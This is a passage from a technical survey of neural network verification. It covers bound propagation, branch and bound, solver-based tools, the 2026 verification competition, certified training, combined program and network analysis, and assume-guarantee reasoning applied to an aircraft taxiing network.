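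### What single-unit bounds miss

All of these methods bound one ReLU at a time, and this limits how tight they can be. Consider

M(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 2. Each sum or difference lies in [−2, 2], so the upper lines give

M ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

Choosing a better line can't fix this, because any convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph from −2 to 2 must also contain the straight line between the graph's ends. Such a shape therefore allows a unit to return 1.5 when its input is 1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 both units receive 1, so every convex method that treats them separately permits an output of 3. Researchers call this limit the *convex relaxation barrier*.

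One remedy is to add constraints that cover several units together. In this example, M ≤ x1 + 1 holds at all four corners of the input square. Because M is convex, the inequality holds throughout the square, and adding it lowers the bound to exactly 2. Two extensions of CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, use such extra linear constraints, called *cutting planes*. But there are many possible groups of units, and finding useful constraints takes time. The verification problem is also NP-complete, so it is unlikely that any fast method gives exact bounds for every network.

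### Branch and bound

The other main remedy is to split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. Branch and bound first tries to prove the specification for the whole input set. If that fails, it picks an undecided ReLU and creates two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off. It then bounds each subproblem and splits again if necessary.

If the specification for M requires an output of at most 2.5, the search goes as follows.

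| Units fixed so far | Upper bound on M | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x1 + 2 | 3 | split the first unit |
| first off | (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 | 2 | proved |
| first on | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 | 3 | split the second unit |
| first on, second on | 2x1 | 2 | proved |
| first on, second off | x1 + x2 | 2 | proved |

When the first unit is off, one bound covers both states of the second, so the tool never has to separate them.

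The search is complete because once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, only a linear program remains. There are finitely many such patterns, so the search must end with a proof or a counterexample, leaving rounding errors aside. But it may have to check every pattern, so in practice the tool stops at a time limit and returns "unknown" if it has not finished.

Each split also adds a fact about the inputs, such as z ≥ 0 for a unit that is on. The β in α,β-CROWN is a multiplier that lets the tool use these facts without calling a slower solver. If z ≥ 0 throughout a branch, then f ≤ f + βz for any β ≥ 0, so an upper bound on f + βz is also an upper bound on f. The tool searches for the β that makes this bound smallest. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle many branches at once.

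### Constraint solvers and learned conflicts

Constraint-based tools reach exact answers from the opposite direction. They begin with an exact description of the network and leave the search to a solver. For an undecided ReLU with output y, the description needs one additional variable a, which must be either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, these constraints force y = z, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. A mixed-integer solver can work with them directly. If the solver relaxes a to any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints combine to give y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line from before. Both families of tools therefore use the same approximation. α,β-CROWN also uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks.

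*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers split the work between a SAT solver, which handles true-or-false choices, and a second solver for arithmetic. Katz and colleagues adapted this scheme to neural networks in 2017 with Reluplex, the predecessor of Marabou. NeuralSAT, a newer tool, runs a SAT-style search over the units and uses abstraction to detect impossible combinations. When it reaches a dead end, it records the choices that caused it as a *conflict* so that it does not repeat them elsewhere.

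Engineers often ask several similar questions about one network, but most verifiers discard what they have learned after each answer. To find out how much noise a classifier tolerates, for example, a tool tests one noise level after another. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) keep the conflicts from one query for use in later ones. Suppose a tool has established that no violation is possible with unit 5 on and unit 9 off. This conflict still holds if the next query allows only a subset of the same inputs and counts no new outputs as violations. A SAT solver stores the conflict, so when the later search turns unit 5 on, the solver can conclude that unit 9 must be on too.

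Stored conflicts can be reused only for queries over the same or a smaller set of inputs. A conflict learned at a noise level of 0.1 is valid at 0.05, but at 0.2 there are new inputs that it does not cover. Conflicts also can't be reused after the network is retrained. Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and tested it on finding noise tolerances, splitting input ranges, and finding a smallest set of input features that determines the network's answer. The largest speed-up was 1.9 times, which is useful for long series of queries but small compared with the exponential growth of the search.

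### The 2026 competition

The most recent yearly competition gives a good picture of what these tools can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 13 tools and a regular track of 24 benchmarks, up from 16 the year before, with 3,373 instances. An instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The organizers ran every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The results for five of the tools were:

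| Tool | Main approach | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | several domains, branch and bound | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with abstraction | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
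| SuperSimple | linear bounds without branching | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Tools have become faster on older problems. The aircraft networks have 300 ReLUs each, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable on/off patterns. Their 186 instances originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. By comparison, the path-by-path tool of Böing and colleagues needed 15 hours for a network with 38 ReLUs.

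α,β-CROWN solved every instance in one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, which supplies nearly a third of all instances. Without that benchmark, the share it solved falls from 94% to 91%. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. PyRAT proved 15 of 18 specifications for the largest network, an image classifier, but none for a 275-parameter benchmark in which a network controls a simulated quadrotor. Each quadrotor specification covers a ring-shaped region of possible states, while the image specifications cover only variations on a single picture, some of them in just one pixel. The size and shape of the input set probably matter at least as much as the size of the network.

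Comparing SuperSimple, a deliberately basic baseline, with α,β-CROWN gives some idea of what branching contributes. SuperSimple produced about a quarter as many proofs overall. On a set of malware classifiers, it proved almost as many specifications as α,β-CROWN, 120 against 121. On image classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, it proved none against 127. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the benchmark's designers had removed the instances that basic CROWN could already prove. SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

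Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. They received penalties for missing or invalid counterexamples as well as for false claims of safety, so the number of penalties does not directly measure unsoundness. An early prototype called Agate received the most, 955. Its developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

False proofs are harder to detect. Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance, so the organizers can usually reject a claim of safety only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of transformer image classifiers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 specifications, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed every instance for which they could find a counterexample, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed. ACT received ten penalties on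 other benchmarks, which is a reason to treat its 200 proofs with caution. Another entrant, SobolBox, reports instances as safe on the basis of sampling and optimization. Its developer says these answers are unsound, but the competition still counts them if no other tool refutes them.

Two benchmarks are designed to test soundness. One encodes 3SAT puzzles with known solutions as networks, much like the construction in the proof that verification is NP-complete. The other hides counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed the second benchmark, and their tool received its only penalty on it.

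Developers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, a programming assistant built on a language model, and it finished second without a penalty. Its counterexamples are easy to check, but its proofs, like those of hand-written tools, depend on the code being correct. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of requiring tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

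### Training networks to be verifiable

Engineers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. *Interval bound propagation* training surrounds each example with a small box of nearby inputs and uses the interval rules to bound the network's outputs over that box. It then lowers the worst error those bounds allow, whereas ordinary training lowers the error at the individual examples. This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow and units that stay on, or stay off, throughout the box. A verifier doesn't need to approximate such units with linear bounds or split them into separate cases.

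Training a network to have narrow intervals lowers its accuracy, because the network has to give up some useful patterns that would make the intervals wide. Newer methods reduce this drop in accuracy by combining the interval error with the error on adversarial images. Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained with one of these methods, MTL-IBP. CIFAR-10 contains pictures in ten categories, and TinyImageNet contains pictures in 200. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the label. A permitted change can alter every pixel value by up to the amount shown, on a scale from 0 to 1.

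| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
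| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary training commonly gives well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At a permitted change of 8/255, the certified networks correctly label fewer than 60% of unaltered pictures. That may be too inaccurate for a classifier in a car. The loss of accuracy could be much smaller for a small controller that reads a few sensor values, but these figures cover only pictures.

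Verification can still take a lot of computing time, even for networks trained in this way. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out, using about 35 days of computing without producing an answer. The competition included 60 queries on these networks, 18 of which had already timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and SuperSimple proved none.

The tools' limits also make it hard to judge the training. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network is more accurate than the normal one but has a lower certified accuracy. If every undecided picture were safe, the wide network's certified accuracy would rise to 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the normal network. The wide network may therefore be less robust, or it may only be harder to verify.

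## How can the program and the network be analysed together?

The host program determines which inputs the network receives, and the network's output determines what the program does next. A tool that analyses only one has to allow for anything the other might do.

A program analyser that cannot look inside the network can assume that the call might return any value, which is called *havocking* the result. This is sound, because the network's real output is among the values allowed, but it usually proves nothing. In the two-ReLU example, the host program computes t = 1.5 − N(x1, x2) and asserts that t is at least 0. If N can take any value, t could be negative, so the analyser can't prove the assertion. Havocking works only for a program that would be safe with any network, such as one that caps N at 1.5 before using it.

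Analysing the network alone has the opposite weakness, because the tool has no information about which inputs the program can send. If x1 and x2 can be any numbers, N has no upper limit. Even if a person restricts both to between 0 and 1, plain intervals still raise the false alarm described earlier.

Suppose the host program calls the network only behind a guard:

```
if x1 >= 0.5 and x2 <= 0.5:
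    t = 1.5 - N(x1, x2)
    assert t >= 0
```

A program analyser can infer from the guard that x1 lies in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [0, 0.5] at the call. These intervals form one of the four boxes from the input-splitting example, so a network analyser that receives them can show that N lies in [0, 1] using plain intervals, without the linear bounds or input splitting it would need if there were no guard. The program analyser can then conclude that t lies in [0.5, 1.5], which proves the assertion.

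### Exchanging sets at the call

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, automated this exchange and named it *neuro-aware program analysis*. They combined Crab, an existing analyser for compiled C programs, with either of two existing network analysers, DeepSymbol and ERAN. All three use abstract interpretation. When Crab reaches a call to the network, the combined tool takes these steps:

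1. It keeps only what Crab has inferred about the network's inputs and converts this into the network analyser's abstract domain.
2. It runs the network analyser on that input set to get an output set.
3. It converts the output set back into Crab's domain.
4. It discards whatever Crab knew about the old value of the result variable and adds the new limits.

A loop makes the two analyses depend on each other, because each output can enlarge the next set of inputs. The tool therefore repeats the exchange until another pass adds no new states, a point called a *fixpoint*. A small loop around the two-ReLU network illustrates this:

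```
x1 = 0
repeat:
    n = N(x1, 0)
    assert 1.5 - n >= 0
    x1 = min(1, n + 0.5)
```

| Pass | x1 at the call | N | x1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

After each pass, the tool merges the new values of x1 with the old ones. The third pass adds nothing, so N never exceeds 1 and the assertion holds however many times the loop runs. For loops that would add new values at every pass without end, program analysers use *widening*, which deliberately overestimates the set of values so that the process stops.

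The conversions between domains are sound as long as they never drop a possible value. But they may add impossible values, which can make the proof fail. If the guard in the first program were x1 ≥ x2, a program analyser that handles linear relations could record it exactly, but a network analyser that accepts only a separate interval for each input could not use it. Both inputs would again range from 0 to 1, and the false alarm would return.

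The same can happen when results pass from the network analyser back to the program analyser. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a network that picks a vehicle's next move, numbered from 0 to 7. Suppose the network analyser shows that only moves 1 and 7 are possible. If the program analyser can store only a single interval, {1, 7} becomes [1, 7], which includes five moves that the network never picks. If one of those five would hit a wall, the tool can no longer prove that the vehicle is safe. The team had this problem in their own experiments and solved it with an abstract domain called Boxes, which can store combinations of intervals such as "1 or 7".

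Christakis and colleagues also had to handle the map, which the program stores in a table. General-purpose analysers often summarize a table in a few values. For a table containing 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13, a single summary gives the range from 0 to 13, even if the program reads only the first seven entries, which never exceed 8. They therefore treated table reads much like network calls. A special-purpose analysis lists the possible positions, looks up the exact entries and returns them to Crab. This works because the program never changes the table after setting it up.

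### The Racetrack study

The team tested the method on Racetrack, a standard AI problem in which a vehicle must cross a grid map and reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. A network uses the vehicle's position, velocity, and distances to goals and obstacles to choose each acceleration. It has 14 inputs, 9 outputs and 64 ReLUs in each hidden layer. The host program, about 400 lines of C, moves the vehicle and checks for crashes. The loop runs for at most 50 steps.

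To make the proofs harder, the team added *environment noise*, which lets the controller ignore the network at any step and set the acceleration to zero. This choice alone allows up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, different runs from one starting point. They switched the noise off near obstacles, where one ignored command could make a crash unavoidable.

The study covers 26 variants with different maps, networks, kinds of noise and controller code. For each variant, the tool analysed every possible start cell separately. It tried to prove that the vehicle always reaches a goal and never crashes, or at least that it never crashes.

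The program analyser alone, which treated the network's output as an arbitrary value, could not prove either property for any start cell on any of the three maps. Replacing Boxes with polyhedra, Crab's other most precise domain, made no difference. The combined analysis did much better. The table shows for how many start cells it proved both properties, using well-trained networks, and the average time per cell.

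| Map | Noise | Proved with DeepSymbol | Time | Proved with ERAN | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | environment | 216 | 14 min 53 s | 214 | 8 min 11 s |
| Large | environment | 455 | 18 min 55 s | 459 | 16 min 42 s |
| Ring | environment | 499 | 11 min 33 s | 485 | 18 min 18 s |
| Small | network | 170 | 15 min 41 s | 181 | 8 min 24 s |
| Large | network | 109 | 13 min 24 s | 131 | 14 min 10 s |
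| Ring | network | 195 | 7 min 57 s | 203 | 13 min 11 s |

In the first three rows, the team switched environment noise off within three cells of an obstacle. The maps have about 230, 550 and 690 free cells, so the DeepSymbol proofs cover roughly 93%, 83% and 73% of the possible starts. Each remaining start may be dangerous or a false alarm, and the analysis does not show which. When the team allowed noise closer to obstacles, they could prove fewer cells safe.

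The network gives each acceleration a confidence value, and the vehicle normally takes the one with the highest. *Network noise* is a different kind of uncertainty, in which the analysis allows any acceleration whose confidence could exceed 0.25. On the large map, this reduced the number of proofs with DeepSymbol from 455 to 109. Part of the fall is probably because the vehicle really is less predictable. But loose bounds on the confidence values also make the analysis allow extra accelerations, and the results do not separate the two causes.

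Analysing the network took between 16% and 37% of the total time with DeepSymbol and between 38% and 65% with ERAN, so the rest of the program sometimes took longer to analyse than the network. Neither analyser was better in every case, so Christakis and colleagues suggest running both and either taking the first answer or combining their proofs.

Worse networks generally led to fewer proofs. The team called a network good if it collected more than 70% of the maximum reward, moderate at about 50% and poor at about 30%. The exception was on the large map, where they could prove "no crash, but perhaps no arrival" for more cells with the poor network than with the moderate one. They suspect this is because training penalized crashes more than getting stuck, so a network may learn to avoid walls before it learns to reach the goal.

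In another experiment, the controller checked the network's choices before acting. It simulated one or three further steps and reversed the chosen acceleration if the simulation predicted a crash, much as a safety shield would. On the small map with a moderate network, the tool could then prove some cells that it could not prove before. But each extra step adds another network call to analyse, and the average time per cell rose from 28 minutes to 72 with one step and 107 with three. With three steps, the tool also failed to prove a few cells that it could prove with one, because the more complicated program made the analysis less precise.

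Racetrack is much simpler than real driving, as Christakis and colleagues acknowledge. The vehicle moves on a grid, the program uses only whole numbers, and each proof covers one start cell and at most 50 steps. The network also receives distances directly, whereas a car must estimate them from sensors, often with a perception network far too large for this method. Still, the study shows that a tool can automatically prove a system property of a real C program without a person first working out which properties the network must satisfy.

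### Replacing the call with a contract

Neuro-aware analysis runs the network analyser again on each pass through a loop, and it has to start over if either part changes. A contract separates the two tasks. For the two-ReLU example, it could say that if x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, then N is at most 1.5. The proof then has three parts:

- The host program only ever sends inputs between 0 and 1.
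- The assertion holds if a *stub*, which may return any value up to 1.5, replaces the network.
- The real network satisfies the contract.

The stub is a havocked call with one added assumption, which is enough to prove the assertion. The third part is an ordinary network verification problem. Engineers only have to repeat that part after retraining the network, and only the first two after changing the program.

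Finding the right contract can be difficult. "N is at most 0.9" would be strong enough for the program, but it is false. "N is at most 2" is true, but it allows t = −0.5. Any limit from 1 to 1.5 works.

*CONVER* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search for C functions. A language model proposes a contract for each function, and a conventional verifier checks both the function and the program that calls it. If the function violates its contract, the model relaxes the contract. If the calling program fails verification, the model strengthens the contract. A bad suggestion cannot produce a false proof, because the verifier has to confirm both sides. On a set of 45 simple C programs, the tool succeeded on 82% to 96%, depending on the language model. On six programs that parse security certificates, it succeeded on only two or three. The tested functions were hand-written, but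 the soundness argument doesn't depend on who or what wrote them. If the stub allows everything the real component can do, any safety property that holds with the stub also holds with the component.

### From metres to network inputs

The host program and the network usually work in different units. A program may store positions in metres, while the network receives numbers scaled to between 0 and 1. A network verifier can only check statements about the scaled numbers. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) use the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the program with proofs about the network. Their language, Vehicle, lets an engineer write the contract once, in physical units, and compiles it into the form each tool needs.

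Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. At each step, the network receives the current sensor reading s₁ and the previous one s₀, and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The system property is that the car stays on the road, so its position must stay within 3 metres of the centre. The contract for the network is:

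if s₀ and s₁ lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then −1.25 < c + 2s₁ − s₀ < 1.25

The expression comes from the car's motion. If the last two positions were p₀ and p₁ and nothing changed, the next would be 2p₁ − p₀. The network adds c and the change in the wind adds g, so

p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c + g

Each reading is the true position plus an error, so s₀ = p₀ + e₀ and s₁ = p₁ + e₁. Substituting these gives

p₂ = (c + 2s₁ − s₀) − 2e₁ + e₀ + g

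The contract keeps the bracket below 1.25 in size. The sensor errors contribute at most 0.75 and the wind at most 1, so the total is below 3 and the car stays on the road. Its next sensor reading is within 3.25 of the centre, as the contract requires for the next call, so the same argument applies at every step. Daggitt and colleagues prove this part in Agda, an *interactive theorem prover*, a program that checks each step of a proof written by a person.

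The network, however, receives (s + 4)/8 instead of s. If z₀ and z₁ are the scaled readings, the input limits become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the contract becomes

2.75 < c + 16z₁ − 8z₀ < 5.25

Vehicle does this algebra and sends two queries to the network verifier Marabou, as Daggitt and colleagues show in full. One searches for an input that makes the middle expression at most 2.75, and the other for one that makes it at least 5.25. If neither search has a solution, the network satisfies the contract. Without such a tool, people usually write the specification separately for training, the verifier and the theorem prover, then judge informally whether the three versions agree. A mistake would be easy to miss, since 2.75 and 5.25 do not correspond to any distance on the road.

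Vehicle can also turn the contract into a training objective that penalizes the network for violating it. This makes a successful proof more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so the verifier still has to check the trained network.

Agda cannot handle a large network directly. The largest networks that anyone had verified entirely inside an interactive theorem prover had a few hundred units. Vehicle therefore gives Agda the contract and the verifier's result, but not the network's weights. It also stores a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until the verifier checks the new version.

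Under this arrangement, Agda must accept the result without checking it. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that Vehicle translates specifications correctly for the verifier and for training, but have not proved this for its export to Agda. They hope to add certificates that Agda could check. Their proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, which it is not on a real computer.

Vehicle can prove only what Marabou could prove from a correctly written query. It rejects contracts with nonlinear conditions, such as a limit on the product of two inputs, and those that mix "for every" with "there exists". It is also of little use for vision and language, where nobody can write an exact contract. The car's network has only three layers. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy, but they believe it is the first complete modular proof to combine an automatic network verifier with an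 interactive theorem prover.

Yes-or-no inputs, like scaling, can contribute to the embedding gap. The network receives each such input as 1 or 0. A verifier could check the two cases separately, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional input of this kind. Cordeiro and colleagues report that people commonly allow the whole range from 0 to 1 instead. This is sound, but the verifier may then find a counterexample at a value such as 0.97, which means neither yes nor no.

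Cordeiro and colleagues also compare Vehicle with CAISAR, a platform with its own high-level specification language. CAISAR can translate one specification for many verifiers, which is useful in practice because the best verifier varies from problem to problem. Vehicle supports far fewer verifiers and cannot combine them. CAISAR can also handle specifications that involve several networks, and it can load a data set so that an engineer does not have to write a separate condition for each image. But its types don't record vector sizes, so it misses some errors that Vehicle would catch before verification begins. When they made the comparison in early 2025, Vehicle was the only tool they knew of that was designed to close the embedding gap.

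### Contracts that have only passed tests

Sometimes a program is small enough to verify but calls a component that is not. For such cases, *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts* (Uppar, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) proposes proving that the calling program, or *client*, is correct if the component satisfies certain contracts, and only testing whether it does.

The Dualis tool searches for suitable contracts automatically. It first proposes contracts strong enough to prove the client correct. A test generator then runs the component on many inputs to look for violations. If it finds one, Dualis adds the observed behaviour to a list of cases that the contract must allow, and tries again. It stops when the proof succeeds and the tests find no violations.

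Uppar and colleagues distinguish *modular* contracts, which must hold however a program uses the component, from *contextual* contracts, which only have to hold for the calls that a particular client makes. Suppose a client puts only non-negative numbers into a set, later removes them and adds them up, and asserts that the total is not negative. "Removing an element never returns a negative number" is false for sets in general but true in this client. Contextual contracts rely on the program limiting what the component has to handle, as the guard does in the two-ReLU example.

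The Dualis evaluation covered 43 C++ programs that use data-structure libraries, some of them about 3,000 lines long. The most successful version, which used a language model to propose contracts, handled 38 programs with modular contracts and 41 with contextual ones. A version that used decision trees instead of a language model handled 19 and 21. SeaHorn, an established automatic verifier, proved only seven.

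These successes are weaker than ordinary proofs, because an incorrect program can pass. Uppar and colleagues describe a client that repeatedly adds random numbers from 1 to 10 to a counter. It puts only positive numbers into a set, unless the counter ends at exactly 1729, when it also inserts a negative one. Tests of the whole program are unlikely to hit that case and refute the false contextual contract "removing an element always returns a positive number". Dualis could then use this contract to "prove" the program correct. A modular contract would not fail in this way, because the test generator could insert a negative number into the set directly, but it can still be false on an untested input.

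Uppar and colleagues apply their method to ordinary libraries, not to neural networks. It could in principle be used with a network, but the tests would probably provide less assurance. The faulty version of the two-ReLU network, which computes 2 · ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), violates the contract N ≤ 1.5 on about 3% of its inputs, so a hundred random tests would have about a 96% chance of finding a violation. But failures can be much rarer in networks with many inputs, like the isolated perception errors that Sadeghi and colleagues found for motion planners.

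## How can the system be checked when the network is too large to analyse?

Boeing is developing an experimental system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet receives a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels and returns the plane's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading in degrees relative to that line. A controller uses these two numbers to steer, and the next picture shows the result. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

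TaxiNet has 216,000 inputs, compared with 14 for Racetrack's network. Size is only part of the difficulty, since verifiers have handled much larger image networks when the specification covered small variations on a single picture. A proof about the plane would have to cover every picture the camera could take from a given position, in any light and weather. Nobody can express that set as a formula, and Dreossi and colleagues point out that researchers don't even agree on what correctness means for a perception component. One approach is to leave the network out of the proof and establish as much as possible about everything around it.

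### The assume-guarantee rule

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* splits the system in two. Let M₁ be the controller and the aircraft, M₂ the camera and the network, and P the system property. The rule is:

if M₁ satisfies P whenever assumption A holds, and M₂ guarantees A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P

A does the same job as the contract that stands in for a network call. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu proposed using the rule for systems with neural networks, and illustrated it with a car at a traffic light. P requires the car to stop within three seconds whenever the light is red. The contract for M₁ requires the car to stop within three seconds whenever the classifier's output is "red". This contract doesn't mention pictures, so an ordinary *model checker*, which explores every state of a model, can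 check it. The remaining step is to show that the classifier outputs "red" for every picture of a red light.

One approach is to check the network one region of inputs at a time. A clustering algorithm finds groups of training inputs that lie close together and share a label. A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives that label throughout a ball around each group. On an aircraft collision-avoidance system, this gave 177 proven regions. In 125 of them the network always gives the right label, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong label.

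The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs each. For a network that takes images, balls around the training examples would contain a tiny share of all possible photographs of red lights. Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed a guard that switches to a fail-safe action outside the proven regions, but the images from a car's camera would probably fall outside those regions most of the time.

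### Computing the weakest assumption

Five years later, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, started from the other end. They worked out what the controller and aircraft need from the network, without analysing the network at all. They first checked that the taxiing system is safe with perfect perception, which rules out faults that no network could repair. They then let the perception part return any output at any time and computed the assumption as follows:

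1. Combine the models of the controller and aircraft, and mark every violation of P as an error.
2. Work backwards from the errors. If a state leads to an error through steps that the network cannot influence, such as the aircraft's own movement, mark that state too.
3. Hide everything the assumption may not mention, and merge states that can no longer be told apart. If a merged group contains an error, treat the whole group as an error.
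4. Delete the errors, but keep allowing any sequence that the controller and aircraft could never produce.

The result is an *automaton*, a set of states connected by labelled arrows. Here the labels are network outputs, and a sequence of outputs satisfies the assumption if it follows the arrows. When the labels include both the true and the estimated positions, this is the *weakest assumption*, meaning that the system is safe exactly when its perception part satisfies it. The plane's true position isn't available during operation, so the team also computed a version that uses only the estimates. Such a version can be stricter than necessary, and for some systems it permits nothing at all.

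The simplest taxiing model has three positions (left, centre and right) and three headings, so the network has nine possible outputs. The controller maps these to three commands. For example, it commands a right turn if the estimate is "centre, heading left", "left, straight" or "left, heading left". The table lists the effect of each command in the model.

| True position and heading | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
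|---|---|---|---|
| centre, straight | no change | left, heading left | right, heading right |
| centre, heading left | left, heading left | unsafe | centre, straight |
| centre, heading right | right, heading right | centre, straight | unsafe |
| left, straight | no change | unsafe | centre, heading right |
| left, heading left | unsafe | unsafe | left, straight |
| right, straight | no change | centre, heading left | unsafe |
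| right, heading right | unsafe | right, straight | unsafe |

The automaton has seven states, one for each row, and forbids outputs that would cause an unsafe command. It can track the plane's true position from the estimates alone because the plane starts at a known point, in the centre and heading straight, and each command has exactly one effect. The guarantee depends on both facts. If a gust pushed the real plane sideways, the automaton would be in the state for the wrong row and might permit a dangerous output.

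Dividing the taxiway more finely makes the models larger, but the assumption grows much more slowly than the model of the controller and aircraft.

| Position zones | States in controller and aircraft model | States in assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

The 101 zones and three headings give 303 combinations. The plane can reach all but two of them, so there are 301 states.

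Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. The assumption can still be used as a test, since simulators produce pictures in sequence and a program can check whether the network's outputs follow the arrows. The team also extracted *local specifications*, which apply to one picture at a time. For example, if the plane is more than 2.7 metres to the right and heading more than 11.66 degrees to the right, only a left turn is safe. The network is then allowed to output "right, heading right", "right, straight" or "centre, heading right", because the controller turns left in all three cases.

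This is much more lenient than requiring the correct answer. If errors in position and heading are independent, the team's error rates imply that the network is exactly right on about 31% of pictures from this state and gives one of the three permitted answers on about 74%. It fails the specification on the rest. Boeing is using the specifications to help work out what to require of the network.

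The automaton can also run alongside the network and stop the plane at the first forbidden output. A model checker confirmed that, with this monitor, the plane never leaves the taxiway in the taxiing model. The team then estimated the probability that the monitor would stop the plane, using two versions of the network with different accuracy. For both, the probability approached 1 as the run grew longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

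### Measured error rates in place of the network

A developer may also want to know how likely a failure is without such a monitor. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, estimated this by replacing the camera and network with a table of measured errors. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures with known positions and headings and counted its answers. Such a table of true against estimated values is a *confusion matrix*. The one for heading was:

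| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages become probabilities in a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the probability of reaching an error within a given number of steps. The size of the chain depends on the number of different outputs, not the number of weights, so PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to answer a query over 30 steps.

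A two-step calculation shows how this works. The study uses five position zones, and the plane starts in the centre, heading straight. From there, TaxiNet places the plane in the centre on 84.2% of pictures, to the left on 1.0% and to the right on 14.8%. The controller turns right if the estimate is "centre, heading left", or if it is "left" with any heading except right. The probability of a right turn is therefore

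0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) ≈ 0.266

The plane is now to the right of the centre line and heading right, and another right turn would take it past the 35-degree limit. In this state TaxiNet wrongly reports "centre" on 33.9% of pictures and "left" on 0.1%, so the probability of that turn is

0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) ≈ 0.037

Multiplying the two gives about 1%. The mirror-image path, with two left turns, adds almost nothing because TaxiNet rarely makes an error when the plane is heading left.

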